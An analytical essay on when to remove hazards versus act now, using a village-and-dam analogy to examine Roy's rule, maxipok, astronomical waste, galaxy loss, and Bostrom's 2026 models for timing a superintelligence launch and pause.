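Farming is different because the village loses a harvest for every year it spends on the cleanup, even if the dam holds. Suppose that once the reservoir is empty, each further ten years of work on the valley's defences halves the remaining hazard. If the valley could be farmed forever and nobody discounted future harvests, even the expected-value rule would lead to an absurd result. Halving a hazard rate of 0.1% has a break-even time of 693 years, and halving it again has one of 1,386. Another decade of work would always seem worthwhile, so a village that followed the rule would never plant.

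We can avoid this by assuming the valley will last only a limited time. Suppose the river will change course in 500 years and leave the valley dry, whatever happens to the dam.

| Years of cleanup before planting | Chance of a catastrophe within 500 years | Expected harvests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.3% | 99 |
| 10 | 44.6% | 351 |
| 20 | 29.5% | 382 |
| 30 | 20.7% | 395 |
| 40 | 16.1% | 397 |
| 50 | 13.7% | 394 |
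| 100 | 11.4% | 355 |
| 500 | 11.3% | 0 |

To maximize expected value, the villagers should clean for forty years and then plant. If the flood counts as the disaster, Roy's rule would require them to spend all 500 years working on the defences and never farm the valley, because each decade of work lowers the chance of a flood a little further.

One way to avoid this is to set a ceiling on the chance of ruin and pick the most profitable plan below it. *Utility Analysis of Chance-Constrained Portfolio Selection* (Arzac, 1974) shows that a fixed ceiling conflicts with expected-utility theory, because no gain, however large, could make up for going slightly over it. In the paper's example, three mixes of two assets have chances of ruin of 35%, 55% and 75%, and expected final wealth of 0.89, 0.97 and 1.12. An investor with a ceiling of 60% would choose the middle mix, but tossing a coin between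 the other two would give the same 55% chance of ruin and a higher expected wealth, about 1.0.

Arzac shows that someone who cares only about expected wealth and the chance of ruin, and who accepts the axioms of expected utility, must subtract a fixed penalty for ruin to be consistent. The villagers must therefore decide how many harvests they would give up to avoid a flood, beyond those it would destroy. If the answer is less than about 143, they should still clean for forty years. If it is between 143 and about 520, they should clean for fifty. A higher penalty means a longer cleanup, but no finite penalty justifies cleaning for all 500 years.

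A ceiling raises another problem if no plan can meet it. Roumasset (2023), in *Lexicographic Ordering and Loss Aversion among Low-Income Farmers*, describes a rule that covers this case. He considers rice farmers in the Philippines, for whom a bad enough year could mean selling the water buffalo and then losing the land. The farmer first decides what chance of such a disaster is acceptable, then picks the most profitable technique that stays below that level. If no technique does, the farmer picks the safest.

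In the valley, the choice of plan depends heavily on how much risk the villagers accept. At 20%, every plan with at least forty years of cleanup is safe enough, and they choose forty years, which is also the plan with the highest expected value. At 15%, they choose fifty. At 10%, no plan qualifies, since the dam might burst before anyone finishes draining the reservoir, so they must pick the safest plan and never plant. The villagers might not notice that lowering the limit from 15% to 10% replaces a sensible plan with a useless one, because 10% sounds just as reasonable.

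However, planting before cleaning is sometimes the safer choice. Roumasset points out that a poor farmer may be less likely to fall below the threshold with a new technology than with a traditional one. Similarly, if the village's stored grain will run out in six years and it has no other source of food, planting today may be its safest option.

### Maxipok

Bostrom's maxipok rule is to maximise the chance of an acceptable outcome, meaning one without existential catastrophe. It has a similar form to Roy's rule but applies to humanity. Unlike Roy's rule applied to floods alone, it doesn't recommend endless cleanup, because a permanent loss of potential also counts as an existential catastrophe, and a species that spent its whole future on precautions would have lost its potential in this way.

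The rule can still lead to far too much cleanup. Suppose the villagers count any outcome with at least 250 of the 500 possible harvests as acceptable. They would maximise the chance of such an outcome by working on the defences for 250 years before planting. They could then expect about 222 harvests, compared with 397 if they planted after forty years. Under the rule, harvests beyond the first 250 add no value, so even a tiny gain in safety justifies giving them up.

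Bostrom would reply that, for humanity, reducing risk outweighs delay by an enormous margin. He argues that galaxies last for billions of years, while our actions could realistically delay the settlement of space by only years or decades. He estimates that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. If the future would bring steady value for a billion years, a ten-million-year delay loses 1% of that value. On the same assumption, a ten-year delay breaks even if it lowers the risk by just one in a hundred million. Expected value and maxipok therefore lead to different conclusions about waiting only once the remaining risk is extremely small.

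That comparison counts the time lost but not the danger of waiting. At the 0.18% annual risk that Ord's estimate implies, we should not expect humanity to survive ten million years. If a cleanup would reduce the risk to one in a million per century, the level in Ord's example of a constant low risk, the break-even time with no discounting would be about 6,700 years. A cleanup of a century or two is well below that limit, but humanity would have only about one chance in 180,000 of surviving a cleanup that took the full 6,700 years.

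Bostrom adds that some discounting would not change his conclusion, but under the break-even formula the discount rate would have to be very low. At 3% a year, even removing Ord's risk completely would have to take less than two years to be worth the delay.

The conclusion also depends on counting people who don't exist yet. On a person-affecting view, Bostrom says, safety has to be weighed against speed, because present people can benefit from advanced technology only if they live to see it. Their mortality therefore works much like a discount rate. He supposes that sudden extinction would take about 40 years of life from each living person on average. A constant death rate that left people 40 more years on average would be 2.5% a year. For villagers who cared only about harvests they would live to eat, the break-even time at the 1% dam would be about 8.5 years, so a ten-year cleanup would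 take too long to be worthwhile.

Maxipok can also go wrong without any delay, if the cleanup changes how good the future is. Forethought splits the effect of an action into two parts. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it, with b for doing nothing and x for the action. If a catastrophe is worth zero, the gain from x is

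(P_x − P_b)K_b + P_x(K_x − K_b).

The first term is the gain from changing the risk of catastrophe, and the second is the gain from changing how good the future is if no catastrophe occurs. Maxipok includes only the first term.

Forethought's example is a strong world government that would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1% to 0%, but whose authoritarian control would make the future 5% worse at every later time. If an ordinary good future is worth 1, removing the risk adds 0.01 and the authoritarian control subtracts 0.05. Following maxipok would mean choosing this government, even though it lowers expected value by 0.04. A measure that did this much harm would be worthwhile only if it removed an extinction risk of more than 5%.

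The two rules would agree if futures came in only two kinds, nearly worthless and extremely good, and no action could produce anything in between. Bostrom has suggested that this may be roughly true, since many reasonably good civilisations might improve over time until they were close to the best possible. Forethought doubts this, because a permanent dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid finding out. Another argument is that value might have an upper limit, which any flourishing society would come close to. Many of us would consider a world of a hundred billion happy, free people close to ideal, and few would risk it for a 0.1% chance of something better. Forethought finds this argument inadequate too.

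A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, an EA Forum post, defends a weaker version of the rule. The commenter suggests that most of the ways humanity could permanently settle into a bad path would leave less than 10% of the value it could otherwise have reached, and would therefore count as existential catastrophes. If so, maxipok already covers most of what Forethought says it neglects. But this defense doesn't work for the world government, which leaves 95% of the value in place.

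## What waiting costs

So far, the valley's shrinkage rate has been an invented number. Bostrom and Ord have tried to estimate how much of humanity's future we lose with each year of delay. The loss is enormous when counted in lives or galaxies, but it is a tiny fraction of what remains.

### Bostrom's astronomical waste

In "Astronomical Waste", Bostrom starts from the fact that stars are burning with nobody around to use their energy. An advanced civilisation could use it to support people with good lives, so every year that humanity takes to spread through space costs the lives those stars could have supported. His estimate covers only the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies to which ours belongs, and assumes that future people could be simulated minds running on computers:

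- The supercluster contains about 10^13 stars.
- The resources around one star could power about 10^42 computing operations per second, using technology that so far exists only as designs on paper.
- A human brain performs about 10^17 operations per second, or fewer.

Together the stars could support 10^13 × 10^42 / 10^17 = 10^38 minds at once. If a life lasts about a century, each century of delay loses about 10^38 potential lives, or very roughly 10^29 per second.

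The figure for a star comes from an unpublished manuscript, and some readers will doubt that a simulated mind has experiences. Bostrom therefore gives a lower estimate that counts only biological humans. If ten billion people could live around an average star, the supercluster could hold 10^23 people, and each second of delay would still lose more than 10^13 potential lives. He also mentions a published estimate of 10^46 lives per century, but considers it too generous for a lower bound because it assumes that people could use all the wasted energy.

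Bostrom puts safety ahead of speed, even though reaching the stars one second sooner would add over ten trillion lives, which hardly any charity could match. He estimates that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would do more good than a ten-million-year delay would do harm.

That comparison does not depend on the figure of 10^38. If the stars could support a thousand times fewer people, the losses from a year of delay and from extinction would both be a thousand times smaller, and the ratio between them would stay the same. The huge numbers instead support the claim that the far future matters more than almost anything happening now. According to the EA Forum's entry on astronomical waste, writers who use the phrase now typically mean the loss from failed or flawed expansion, not delayed expansion. That usage fits Bostrom's conclusion better than his own subtitle, which refers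 to the cost of delay.

### Galaxies moving out of reach

Waiting also puts distant galaxies beyond our reach, because the expansion of space is carrying them away from us. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord 2021) calculates that the region we could still affect by setting out today at the speed of light has a radius of 16.5 billion light years and contains about 20 billion galaxies. Its radius shrinks by about one light year per year, on a scale that factors out the expansion of space. The region loses about three galaxies a year. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the fraction lost each year is about 3 in 16.5 billion, which Ord gives as roughly one part in five billion.

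At that rate, it takes 50 million years to lose 1% of the galaxies, so lowering existential risk by one percentage point would offset about 50 million years of delay. A ten-year delay breaks even if it lowers the risk by one in 500 million. If each year of delay also shortens a billion-year future by a year, the two losses add up, and the percentage point offsets about eight million years.

In *The Precipice*, Ord uses the same figure to argue against a "grand strategy of haste". He calculates that even without any gain in safety, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it made spacecraft faster by one part in five billion, or if it improved what people did in each galaxy by that much. He finds that the share of reachable matter lost each year is almost the same for any speed between 2% and 100% of the speed of light. A civilisation limited to a tenth of light speed could reach only a thousandth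 as much matter as one travelling at light speed, but it would lose about the same share of it each year.

The risk of catastrophe during the wait matters far more than the galaxies lost by waiting. Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe per century implies a hazard rate about nine million times the rate at which galaxies are lost. The break-even time for cutting that risk to one in a million per century is about 6,700 years without counting the lost galaxies, and counting them shortens it by about six and a half hours.

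Ord's paper also suggests that unused starlight may be less of a waste than it seems. Stars will radiate less than 0.1% of their mass as light, while matter falling into a black hole can release 5.7% of its mass as energy. If a future civilisation could use even a modest share of that energy, the starlight already lost would hardly matter.

Waiting might even let a civilisation do more with the same energy. The minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information is proportional to temperature, and space is cooling. If temperature were the only limit, a civilisation that waited 500 billion years could do a trillion times as much computing with the same energy. Critics have questioned this scheme, and Ord himself doubts that hardware could work reliably in such cold. But if the scheme did work, a civilisation should secure galaxies early and use them late. Villagers who keep a small seed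 plot alive while they drain the reservoir do something similar, since only the plot is urgent.

All these figures assume that dark energy, which drives the accelerating expansion, stays constant. Berkeley Lab's *New DESI Results Strengthen Hints That Dark Energy May Evolve* (2025) describes evidence that it may be changing. Smithsonian Magazine's *Mysterious dark energy might be weakening* reports that this evidence reaches at most 4.2 sigma, short of the five sigma physicists require for a discovery, and that the astrophysicist George Efstathiou doesn't consider it decisive. Astronomy's *Dark Energy Survey releases Year 6 results* (2026) still describes the expansion as accelerating.

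Mild changes in dark energy would leave Ord's results roughly intact. If dark energy weakened so much that the universe's expansion permanently stopped accelerating, there might be no limit to the number of galaxies we could reach, and we would lose less by waiting. If it grew strong enough to tear matter apart, or if the expansion reversed and the universe collapsed, we would have only a finite time left.

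### Testing the assumptions

Bostrom assumes that later lives count as much as earlier ones. How much delay a gain in safety justifies depends heavily on this assumption. At a discount rate of 1% a year, a year's delay reduces the future's value by about 1%, so a gain of one percentage point in safety justifies only one year of delay.

| What a year of delay costs | Fraction lost per year | Delay worth one percentage point of safety |
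|---|---|---|
| Three galaxies (Ord) | 1 in 5 billion | 50 million years |
| One year of a billion-year future | 1 in 1 billion | 10 million years |
| Discounting at 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 | 10 years |
| Discounting at 1% | 1 in 100 | 1 year |
| Discounting at 3% | 3 in 100 | 4 months |

When Bostrom allows for some discounting, he argues only that the waste is enormous. This is much easier to defend than his claim that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years.

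In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord argues against discounting value at all. Economists have good reasons to discount money, because people can invest it and a richer person gains less from an extra dollar. Neither reason applies to wellbeing itself. People may be impatient for their own treats, but experiments suggest they are roughly indifferent to when others receive benefits.

Bostrom raises a harder problem in a footnote. If our actions could affect infinitely many people, a utilitarian may have to compromise on discounting after all. Ord avoids infinite totals by considering only finite futures, but he admits that the problem can return once their length is uncertain.

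The argument also assumes that value adds up across people, so that a happy life counts just as much however many others exist. If what matters at any time is instead how well people live on average, then a thousand inhabited galaxies are no better than one, and losing galaxies loses no value, although losing years still does. If each additional life adds less value the more people have ever lived, then losing 1% of the future's people would lose less than 1% of its value. Either view gives the far future less weight, but it also reduces the value lost by waiting, which strengthens the case for removing hazards first.

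The philosopher Nick Beckstead points out that astronomical waste can concern people's quality of life instead of their number. In a later comment, he adds that the argument doesn't need to assume any value in creating extra people. If a vast population will exist anyway, it matters a great deal whether their lives go well. In *A relatively atheoretical perspective on astronomical waste*, he argues that the importance of shaping the long-term future grows roughly in proportion to the number of people expected to live in it. The quality-of-life version of the argument gives little reason to rush towards distant galaxies, since nobody is worse off for never having been born there.

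Finally, Bostrom assumes that future lives would be worth living. He calls this a weak assumption, since most people think that even present lives usually are, and a civilisation able to settle the supercluster could probably provide decent conditions. The future could also be much less good than he hopes without changing the exchange rate, because a smaller total reduces the losses from delay and extinction by the same proportion. But if the future were bad on balance, each year of delay would prevent harm, and making humanity safer would make things worse. A plan to remove hazards first would then have no purpose, whatever the hazard rate.

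### Beckstead's adjustment

In 2013 Beckstead accepted most of Bostrom's argument but objected to its last step, the inference that if the far future matters most, reducing existential risk is the best way to help it. Other changes could last just as long, such as changes to the values or institutions that later generations inherit. He proposed the broader conclusion that the best thing to do depends primarily on how we expect our actions to change humanity's long-run path.

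The time spent waiting could be used to improve the future as well as to make survival more likely. In Ord's framework, making every future moment better by a given proportion is worth as much as raising the chance of survival by the same proportion. At his rate of galaxy loss, an improvement of one in a million would justify a 5,000-year delay. So even with a perfectly sound dam, the villagers might have a reason to postpone planting if they needed a few years to agree on a fair way of sharing water that would last for centuries.

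But the improvement must be one that would never have happened otherwise. If the villagers would have agreed on a fair rule in their second decade of farming anyway, the delay gains them only a few better years. Ord regards this as a serious challenge for many proposed improvements. Preventing an existential catastrophe meets this condition much more easily, since by definition nobody can repair the loss later. So Beckstead's broader conclusion seems right in principle, but reducing existential risk still has a practical advantage.

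### Whether the end date moves

The loss from a delay also depends on what ends the future. In the valley, the river will change course in 500 years, so planting ten years later means ten fewer harvests. But suppose the river stayed put and the soil could bear only 400 harvests. Leaving aside the dam and discounting, the villagers would then lose nothing by waiting ten years, because they would get the same 400 harvests later.

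Ord's essay for Forethought, *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), applies this distinction to humanity by asking what would change if all kinds of progress happened a year sooner. If an outside event such as the death of the sun ends humanity, we lose a year at today's quality of life and gain a year at the final, perhaps much higher, quality. But if progress itself causes the end, for example through a technology that destroys whoever discovers it, the end also comes a year sooner, and humanity gets the same future minus one year at today's level. Ord compares this to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps getting better.

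His chapter on humanity's trajectory puts this in symbols. If v₀ is the value of a year now and v₁ the value of a year at the end, then bringing progress forward by t years changes the total by about

(v₁ − v₀)t if the end date is fixed, and −v₀t if it moves too.

A delay has the opposite effect of an advance. It loses (v₁ − v₀)t if the date of humanity's end is fixed, and gains v₀t if the end moves with the delay. Neither amount depends on how long the future lasts, whereas the value of avoiding extinction grows with its length. If humanity could last a million years, the typical lifespan of a species, and spent most of them at a high plateau, a one-year advance would be worth about as much as a one-in-a-million improvement in its chance of surviving the near future. Ord thinks the improvement in survival is much easier to achieve, since advancing everything by a year might take about as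 much effort as everyone alive puts into a year of work.

Ord insists that he isn't arguing against progress. He doesn't try to settle which kind of end is more likely, but he complains that discussions of progress rarely mention the question. He thinks economists usually miss it because they model a future that never ends, in which there is always another year to bring forward.

He also allows an exception that matters for state risks. If advancing by a year means skipping a year's worth of danger, the advance can be good even if later dangers also come sooner. Villagers who would drain the reservoir as soon as they had pumps would benefit from getting the pumps a year earlier, because they would spend one year fewer under the dam. But this is a reason to speed up the cleanup specifically, and someone who accepts it could still want to hold back the technologies that create new hazards.

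### How options disappear

The shrinkage rate treats all options as if they disappear steadily. Some do, but others are lost on a particular date, and rivals can take still others. Each kind of loss affects the choice differently.

*Slow, continuous loss* is the easiest to handle. The loss of galaxies, at one part in five billion a year, is an example. In the valley, suppose the stored seed loses 10% of its value each year, with no discounting and no risk from the work, and that draining would cut the hazard rate from 1% to 0.1%. The loss of seed value then shortens the break-even time from 230 years to about 21. The ten-year cleanup is still well worth finishing, since it yields an expected 333 harvests' worth of value, compared with 100 for planting at once. Planting immediately would be better only if the seed lost more than about 22% a year.

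When *an opportunity expires on a fixed date*, waiting does no harm until that date, when the whole opportunity is lost. Suppose the villagers will lose the right to farm the valley unless they plant within eight years. A ten-year cleanup is then worthless to them, however much safety it brings, and the break-even time of 230 years is irrelevant. They could still complete the two-year first stage of the draining, which cuts the hazard rate to 0.3%, and then plant, for an expected 327 harvests.

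The longest deadline in Ord's work on the universe is the isolation of the Local Group, the 55 or so galaxies that gravity holds together with ours. He estimates that in about 150 billion years nothing, not even light, will be able to cross from there to the next group. The number of galaxies within reach will by then have fallen from 20 billion to those 55. For spacecraft limited to 2% of light speed, the crossing becomes impossible in about 80 billion years. A civilisation that stays on Earth has a much earlier deadline, since the planet will remain habitable for only about another billion years, but even that leaves ample time for a cleanup lasting centuries.

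A more worrying possibility, which Ord considers, is that humanity's values will at some point become locked in, after which nobody could easily improve them. No one knows when this might happen. If humanity were still removing hazards at that point, it might end up safe but unable to pursue a better goal.

If the date is unknown but the chance of the window closing is the same every year, the break-even formula still works, with that chance in place of the shrinkage rate. A 10% yearly chance of losing the right to farm gives the same 21 years as seed that loses 10% of its value a year. After ten years, villagers with the ageing seed have 37% of its original value left, while those with the uncertain right have a 37% chance of being allowed to plant and a 63% chance of nothing. The expected value is the same, but a village that would starve without the valley should not treat the two as equal.

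*Loss to rivals* depends on whether another civilisation settles a region before we do. Bostrom says in a footnote that the larger the region we consider, the less certain we can be that no other civilisation will have settled significant parts of it before we arrive. *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations on prior estimates* (2021) models this competition. In the model, each expanding civilisation occupies a growing sphere of galaxies until it meets another or cosmic acceleration cuts it off, so its final extent depends partly on when it started.

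A rough calculation suggests that even this gives little reason to hurry. Suppose that a rival a billion light years away sets out today, that both civilisations travel at nearly the speed of light, and that space isn't expanding. If humanity also leaves today, the two meet halfway. If humanity leaves a million years later, the boundary moves half a million light years towards us, and we lose 0.1% of our reach in that direction. We would lose a larger share if the rival were much closer, or if it had already set out and was about to arrive.

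On Earth, rivals can matter within years. Suppose planting at once would secure the whole valley, but waiting would let the neighbours claim part of it. Draining first is worth 905 harvests and planting at once only 100, so the villagers should still drain first as long as they expect to keep more than about 11% of the land. But draining may attract the neighbours, since a safe valley is worth more to them too. The villagers therefore can't treat their share as a fixed number, as they can with the ageing of seed.

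Resources that rivals take aren't always wasted. In Bostrom's argument, worthwhile lives count regardless of who lives them, so galaxies that another civilisation filled with such lives wouldn't be wasted. An agent with a narrower goal, such as the survival of its own people or values, stands to lose more by arriving second.

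## When removing the hazard is itself a gamble

So far, the risk of cutting the dam's outlet has been a fixed number, but the villagers could lower it each year by drilling more test holes in the wall, practising on smaller dams and saving up for better pumps. The reservoir would stay full in the meantime, so they have to decide how safe the job must be before they start.

The same choice arises with any technology that could end a lasting danger but might cause a catastrophe when someone first uses it. A geoengineering project might stop dangerous warming or cause a disaster itself. The example worked out in most detail is superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities. It could protect humanity from pandemics and wars, but it could also kill everyone if it didn't work as intended.

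### The best moment to act

In 2021 D. Binder published a very simple model of this choice. According to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026), the best time to act in this model is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard.

The derivation is short. Let h be the hazard rate and P(t) the chance that the step succeeds if the agent takes it after t years of preparation. The agent must first survive those years, so its chance of reaching safety is

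e^(−ht) × P(t).

One more year of waiting shrinks the first factor by a fraction h and raises the second by a fraction P′(t)/P(t), where P′(t) is the yearly gain in the chance of success. Waiting is therefore better as long as P′(t)/P(t) is greater than h. If another year would raise the chance of success from 80% to 82%, a relative gain of 2.5%, villagers under a dam with a 1% hazard rate should wait. If it would only raise the chance from 97% to 97.5%, they should start now.

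Suppose the transition risk q falls by a fraction d each year. The chance of success, 1 − q, then grows by dq a year, and the best moment comes when dq/(1 − q) = h. Solving for q gives the acceptable risk:

q = h / (h + d).

| Hazard rate | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 5% a year | Risk falls 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9% | 2% | 1% |
| 1% | 50% | 17% | 9% |
| 5% | 83% | 50% | 33% |

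The initial risk doesn't appear in the formula. It affects how long the agent should wait, but not how much risk it should accept in the end. At the 0.18% hazard rate that Ord's estimate implies, and with risk falling by 10% a year, humanity should accept a risk of about 1.8%. This figure is too high if the step is superintelligence, because Ord's estimate already includes the danger from AI.

Suppose cutting the outlet today has a 30% chance of causing the flood, preparation lowers that risk by 10% a year, and the dam has a 1% annual hazard rate. The villagers should prepare for about 12 years, until the risk of cutting is down to 9%, which gives them an 81% chance of ending up safe. If they started today, their chance would be 70%. If they waited 34 years, until the risk of cutting was only 1%, their chance would again be about 70%, because the risk of the dam failing during the wait would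 offset most of what they gained by preparing.

Even perfect preparation could not justify waiting more than about 36 years here, because by then the chance that the dam has held is below 70%. If the hazard rate never falls towards zero, taking a step with even a small chance of success is better than never taking it.

The rule can give the wrong answer when progress comes in jumps. Suppose the risk is stuck at 5%, but a new kind of pump will cut it to 1%. The yearly gain is zero, so under the rule, the villagers should start now. Yet waiting for the pump is better if it arrives within about four years.

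Binder's model also assumes that nothing matters except reaching safety. If the harvests lose value through discounting and shrinkage, the villagers should add those rates to h, as in the break-even formula. At a 3% discount rate, the acceptable risk rises from 9% to 29%.

### Why threatened actors take more risk

It makes sense for a single agent to accept more risk when it is in more danger. This causes trouble when several agents could take a step that affects everyone and each considers only the dangers to itself.

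Suppose humanity faces a hazard rate of 0.1% a year, while one government thinks it has a 1% chance each year of being destroyed in a war. If the risk of launching a superintelligent system falls by 10% a year, humanity as a whole should wait until the risk is 1%, but the government would launch at 9%. While the risk is between those figures, the government has reason to take a gamble that is bad for humanity as a whole.

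Safety research can then backfire through *risk compensation*, the tendency to take more risk when something becomes safer, as when a driver with better brakes drives faster. Suppose the launch risk is 15% today and the government plans to launch in five years because it expects to stay in danger. After three years, the danger unexpectedly passes. The launch risk is still 11%, and with the danger gone, the government waits until it falls to 1%. Humanity's total risk over the whole 27 years, including the background danger, is about 3.6%.

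Now suppose that, at the start, researchers publish a technique that halves the launch risk to 7.5%. This is below the government's threshold, so the government launches immediately. Humanity then faces a total risk of 7.5% instead of 3.6%, about twice as high, even though the technique worked as intended.

But if the war danger had lasted, the government would have launched after five years anyway, with a total risk of about 9.5%, and publishing would have helped. So sharing a technique does harm only if the threatened actor would otherwise have held back until its fear passed or someone stopped it. This seems a weak argument for secrecy in general and a better one for making governments feel safer, because a lower hazard rate lowers the risk they will accept.

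### Surgery or Russian roulette

Everyone alive is a threatened actor in this sense, because everyone ages. In 2003, Bostrom put safety far ahead of speed for the sake of all future generations. In his 2026 paper, he instead considers when superintelligence should arrive if only the interests of existing people count, which is a person-affecting view.

Critics of AI development often compare it to Russian roulette, and some want a global halt. Bostrom objects that someone who declines to play Russian roulette is safe, whereas 170,000 people already die every day. He prefers to compare it to surgery for severe heart disease. The patient faces a small daily risk of death that accumulates without surgery. The operation may kill the patient but could also add many healthy years. A better surgeon might become available later, if the patient lives that long. Ageing is the state risk here, and launching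 superintelligence is the transition risk.

His first model offers only two options, launching now or never. Without superintelligence, people have on average about 40 years left. With it, he supposes, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If a launch kills everyone with probability x, it raises life expectancy when

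(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below about 97%.

The threshold is so high because 1,400 years is 35 times 40 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the threshold would be 33%. Bostrom considers 1,400 years conservative, since superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infections. He adds that a misaligned system, one whose goals conflict with ours, might not kill everyone, in which case people could tolerate an even higher chance of misalignment.

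The model also assigns failure a value of zero, so it leaves out outcomes worse than death. If a failed launch were as bad as 1,400 years of life are good, the threshold would fall from 97% to 49%.

### How long existing people should wait

The second model lets people delay the launch while safety research reduces the risk. They then face much the same choice as the villagers, with a 2.5% yearly death rate in place of the dam. If m₀ is the death rate before a successful launch, m₁ the rate after it and r the rate at which the launch risk falls, Bostrom's solution implies that people should launch once the risk is down to

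(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

This is nearly h/(h + d). The small subtraction accounts for the remaining 40 years of life that people could lose. If the launch risk falls by 10% a year, the acceptable risk is about 19%.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the best delay for a range of starting risks:

| Yearly fall in risk | 5% risk at start | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | launch now | launch now | launch now | launch now | never |
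| 1% | launch now | launch now | launch now | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

Long delays make sense only when the starting risk is high and progress in reducing it is fairly slow. If progress is fast, a short delay is enough, and if it is very slow, people die during the wait while the risk barely falls.

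If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, launching at once gives an expected 700 years of life, and waiting the recommended 9.4 years gives about 910. Waiting 40 years would cut the risk below 1% but give only about 540 expected years, because most people alive today would be dead by then.

Bostrom then changes what people value. The thresholds below follow from his formulas, and the delays come from his tables.

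| What people value | Highest acceptable risk if it never falls | Best delay if the risk starts at 50% and falls 10% a year |
|---|---|---|
| All years equally | 97% | 9.4 years |
| Later years less, at 3% a year | 44% | 11.3 years |
| The same, with life twice as good after launch | 72% | 6.7 years |
| The same, with life ten times as good after launch | 94% | 4.1 years |

At a 3% discount rate, 1,400 expected years count for about 33, and 40 years count for about 18. A successful launch then offers less than twice what people already have, so they should be more careful. If life after the launch would be much better, however, discounting favours an earlier launch, because impatient people don't want to wait for the better life. Binder's model always gives this second result, since it assigns no value to anything before the step.

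However much living conditions would improve, people should wait as long as safety is improving faster than death and discounting reduce the value of success. With a 3% discount rate and risk falling by 10% a year, they should never launch at a risk above about 34%.

Many people would also refuse a coin toss between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately, which suggests that each additional year matters less to them than the one before. Bostrom accounts for this with a curve from health economics. If life is twice as good after launch, the best delay in the same example rises from 6.7 to 8.4 years, and people still launch at a risk of about 21%.

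These averages combine people whose interests conflict. Under the undiscounted formula, with risk falling by 10% a year, someone who expects to live 10 more years should accept a launch risk of 48%, while someone who expects 60 should accept only 13%. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off would favour an earlier launch, because the old, sick and poor have less to lose and less time to wait. The view that life beyond about 70 adds little would favour the young and a later launch, but he thinks this view depends on how unpleasant old age is today.

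### Fast to the capability, then a pause

Nobody can launch superintelligence yet, so Bostrom divides the wait into the time before a system is ready and any deliberate pause afterwards. He expects safety research to speed up once researchers can study the actual system and use it to help them. In his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years of the pause, 25% for the next year, 5% or 10% for the following five years, and 2% after that.

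Suppose the risk of launching a system would be 50% today, the system is five years away, and the risk falls by 5% a year until then. The best pause is 1.3 years, which brings the risk down to about 20%. If people could also speed up development, the best strategy in the model would be to skip the five years entirely and still pause for 1.3 years, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". They would launch five years sooner, at a risk of about 26%.

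The exact length of the recommended pause has little significance, because the recommendations cluster at 0.3, 1.3 and 6.3 years, the points where Bostrom assumes that progress slows. If the burst of progress lasted four years instead of 1.3, the advice could change accordingly. The case for haste also assumes that faster development doesn't make the system more dangerous or leave researchers less able to use the pause. If skipping five years of preparation weakened the later burst, there would be less reason to hurry.

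The general point about when to pause seems sounder. A year-long pause adds more safety when safety is improving quickly, and the villagers would likewise learn more from testing the outlet than from another year of planning.

Testing can improve the timing further. In another version of the model, nobody knows how dangerous the system is, and it passes or fails a series of imperfect tests. The best plan is a rule for responding to the results instead of a fixed launch date. In one scenario, testing doubles the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and cuts the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, it shortens the pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years, and the risk rises from 15.4% to 16.9%. People are better off by their own standards in both cases, although the gain is below 4% in every scenario. Testing helps only if the decision-maker is willing to act on a bad result.

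A real pause could go wrong in ways the model leaves out. It might come too early, so that people see no benefit and refuse to pause again when it matters. Development might move to secret programmes or less careful countries. Computing hardware might keep improving, making progress more abrupt when the pause ends. Or a temporary pause might become permanent, because each time the launch date arrives, whoever is in charge prefers to wait a little longer. Bostrom is most favourable to a pause in which a leading developer uses up its lead over competitors, since it ends by itself when they catch up. But he notes that any lead is now only months long.

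### Objections to Bostrom's paper

The most important omission is future generations. Suppose humanity's background hazard rate is 0.1% in the example with a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year. Binder's rule is to wait about 38 years, which would give humanity a 95% chance of a good outcome. Launching after 9.4 years, which is best for existing people in Bostrom's basic model, would give it an 81% chance. But about 61% of the people alive today would die during the longer wait. Much of the disagreement about timing is over how to weigh humanity's better odds against those deaths.

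Even a modest concern for later generations would justify a much longer wait. If existing people were willing to give up a tenth of their expected 910 years, they could wait almost 20 years instead of nine, and the launch risk would fall from 19% to about 6%.

In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one commenter says that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on a tenuous chance of immortality. This is only partly right, because a small enough chance would fail Bostrom's go/no-go test. But a 3% chance would pass, so by that test a medieval king who thought his alchemist's elixir had a 3% chance of working should have risked everyone's life for it. Most people would regard that as monstrous, surely because they care about more than the expected lifespan of those already alive.

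Bostrom replies that he doesn't claim the person-affecting view is correct. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view, and that it is useful to work out what each part implies on its own. He had planned a second analysis, aimed at minimising existential risk, but set it aside and says he may never write it.

That reply doesn't satisfy the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström. In *Full speed ahead!*, he calls the paper's restriction to existing people a "deniability clause" because it lets Bostrom publish an argument for rushing ahead and then disown it when challenged. He holds Bostrom responsible for choosing to publish this half of the analysis first, and is especially worried that AI executives and politicians will treat the results as a guide to policy.

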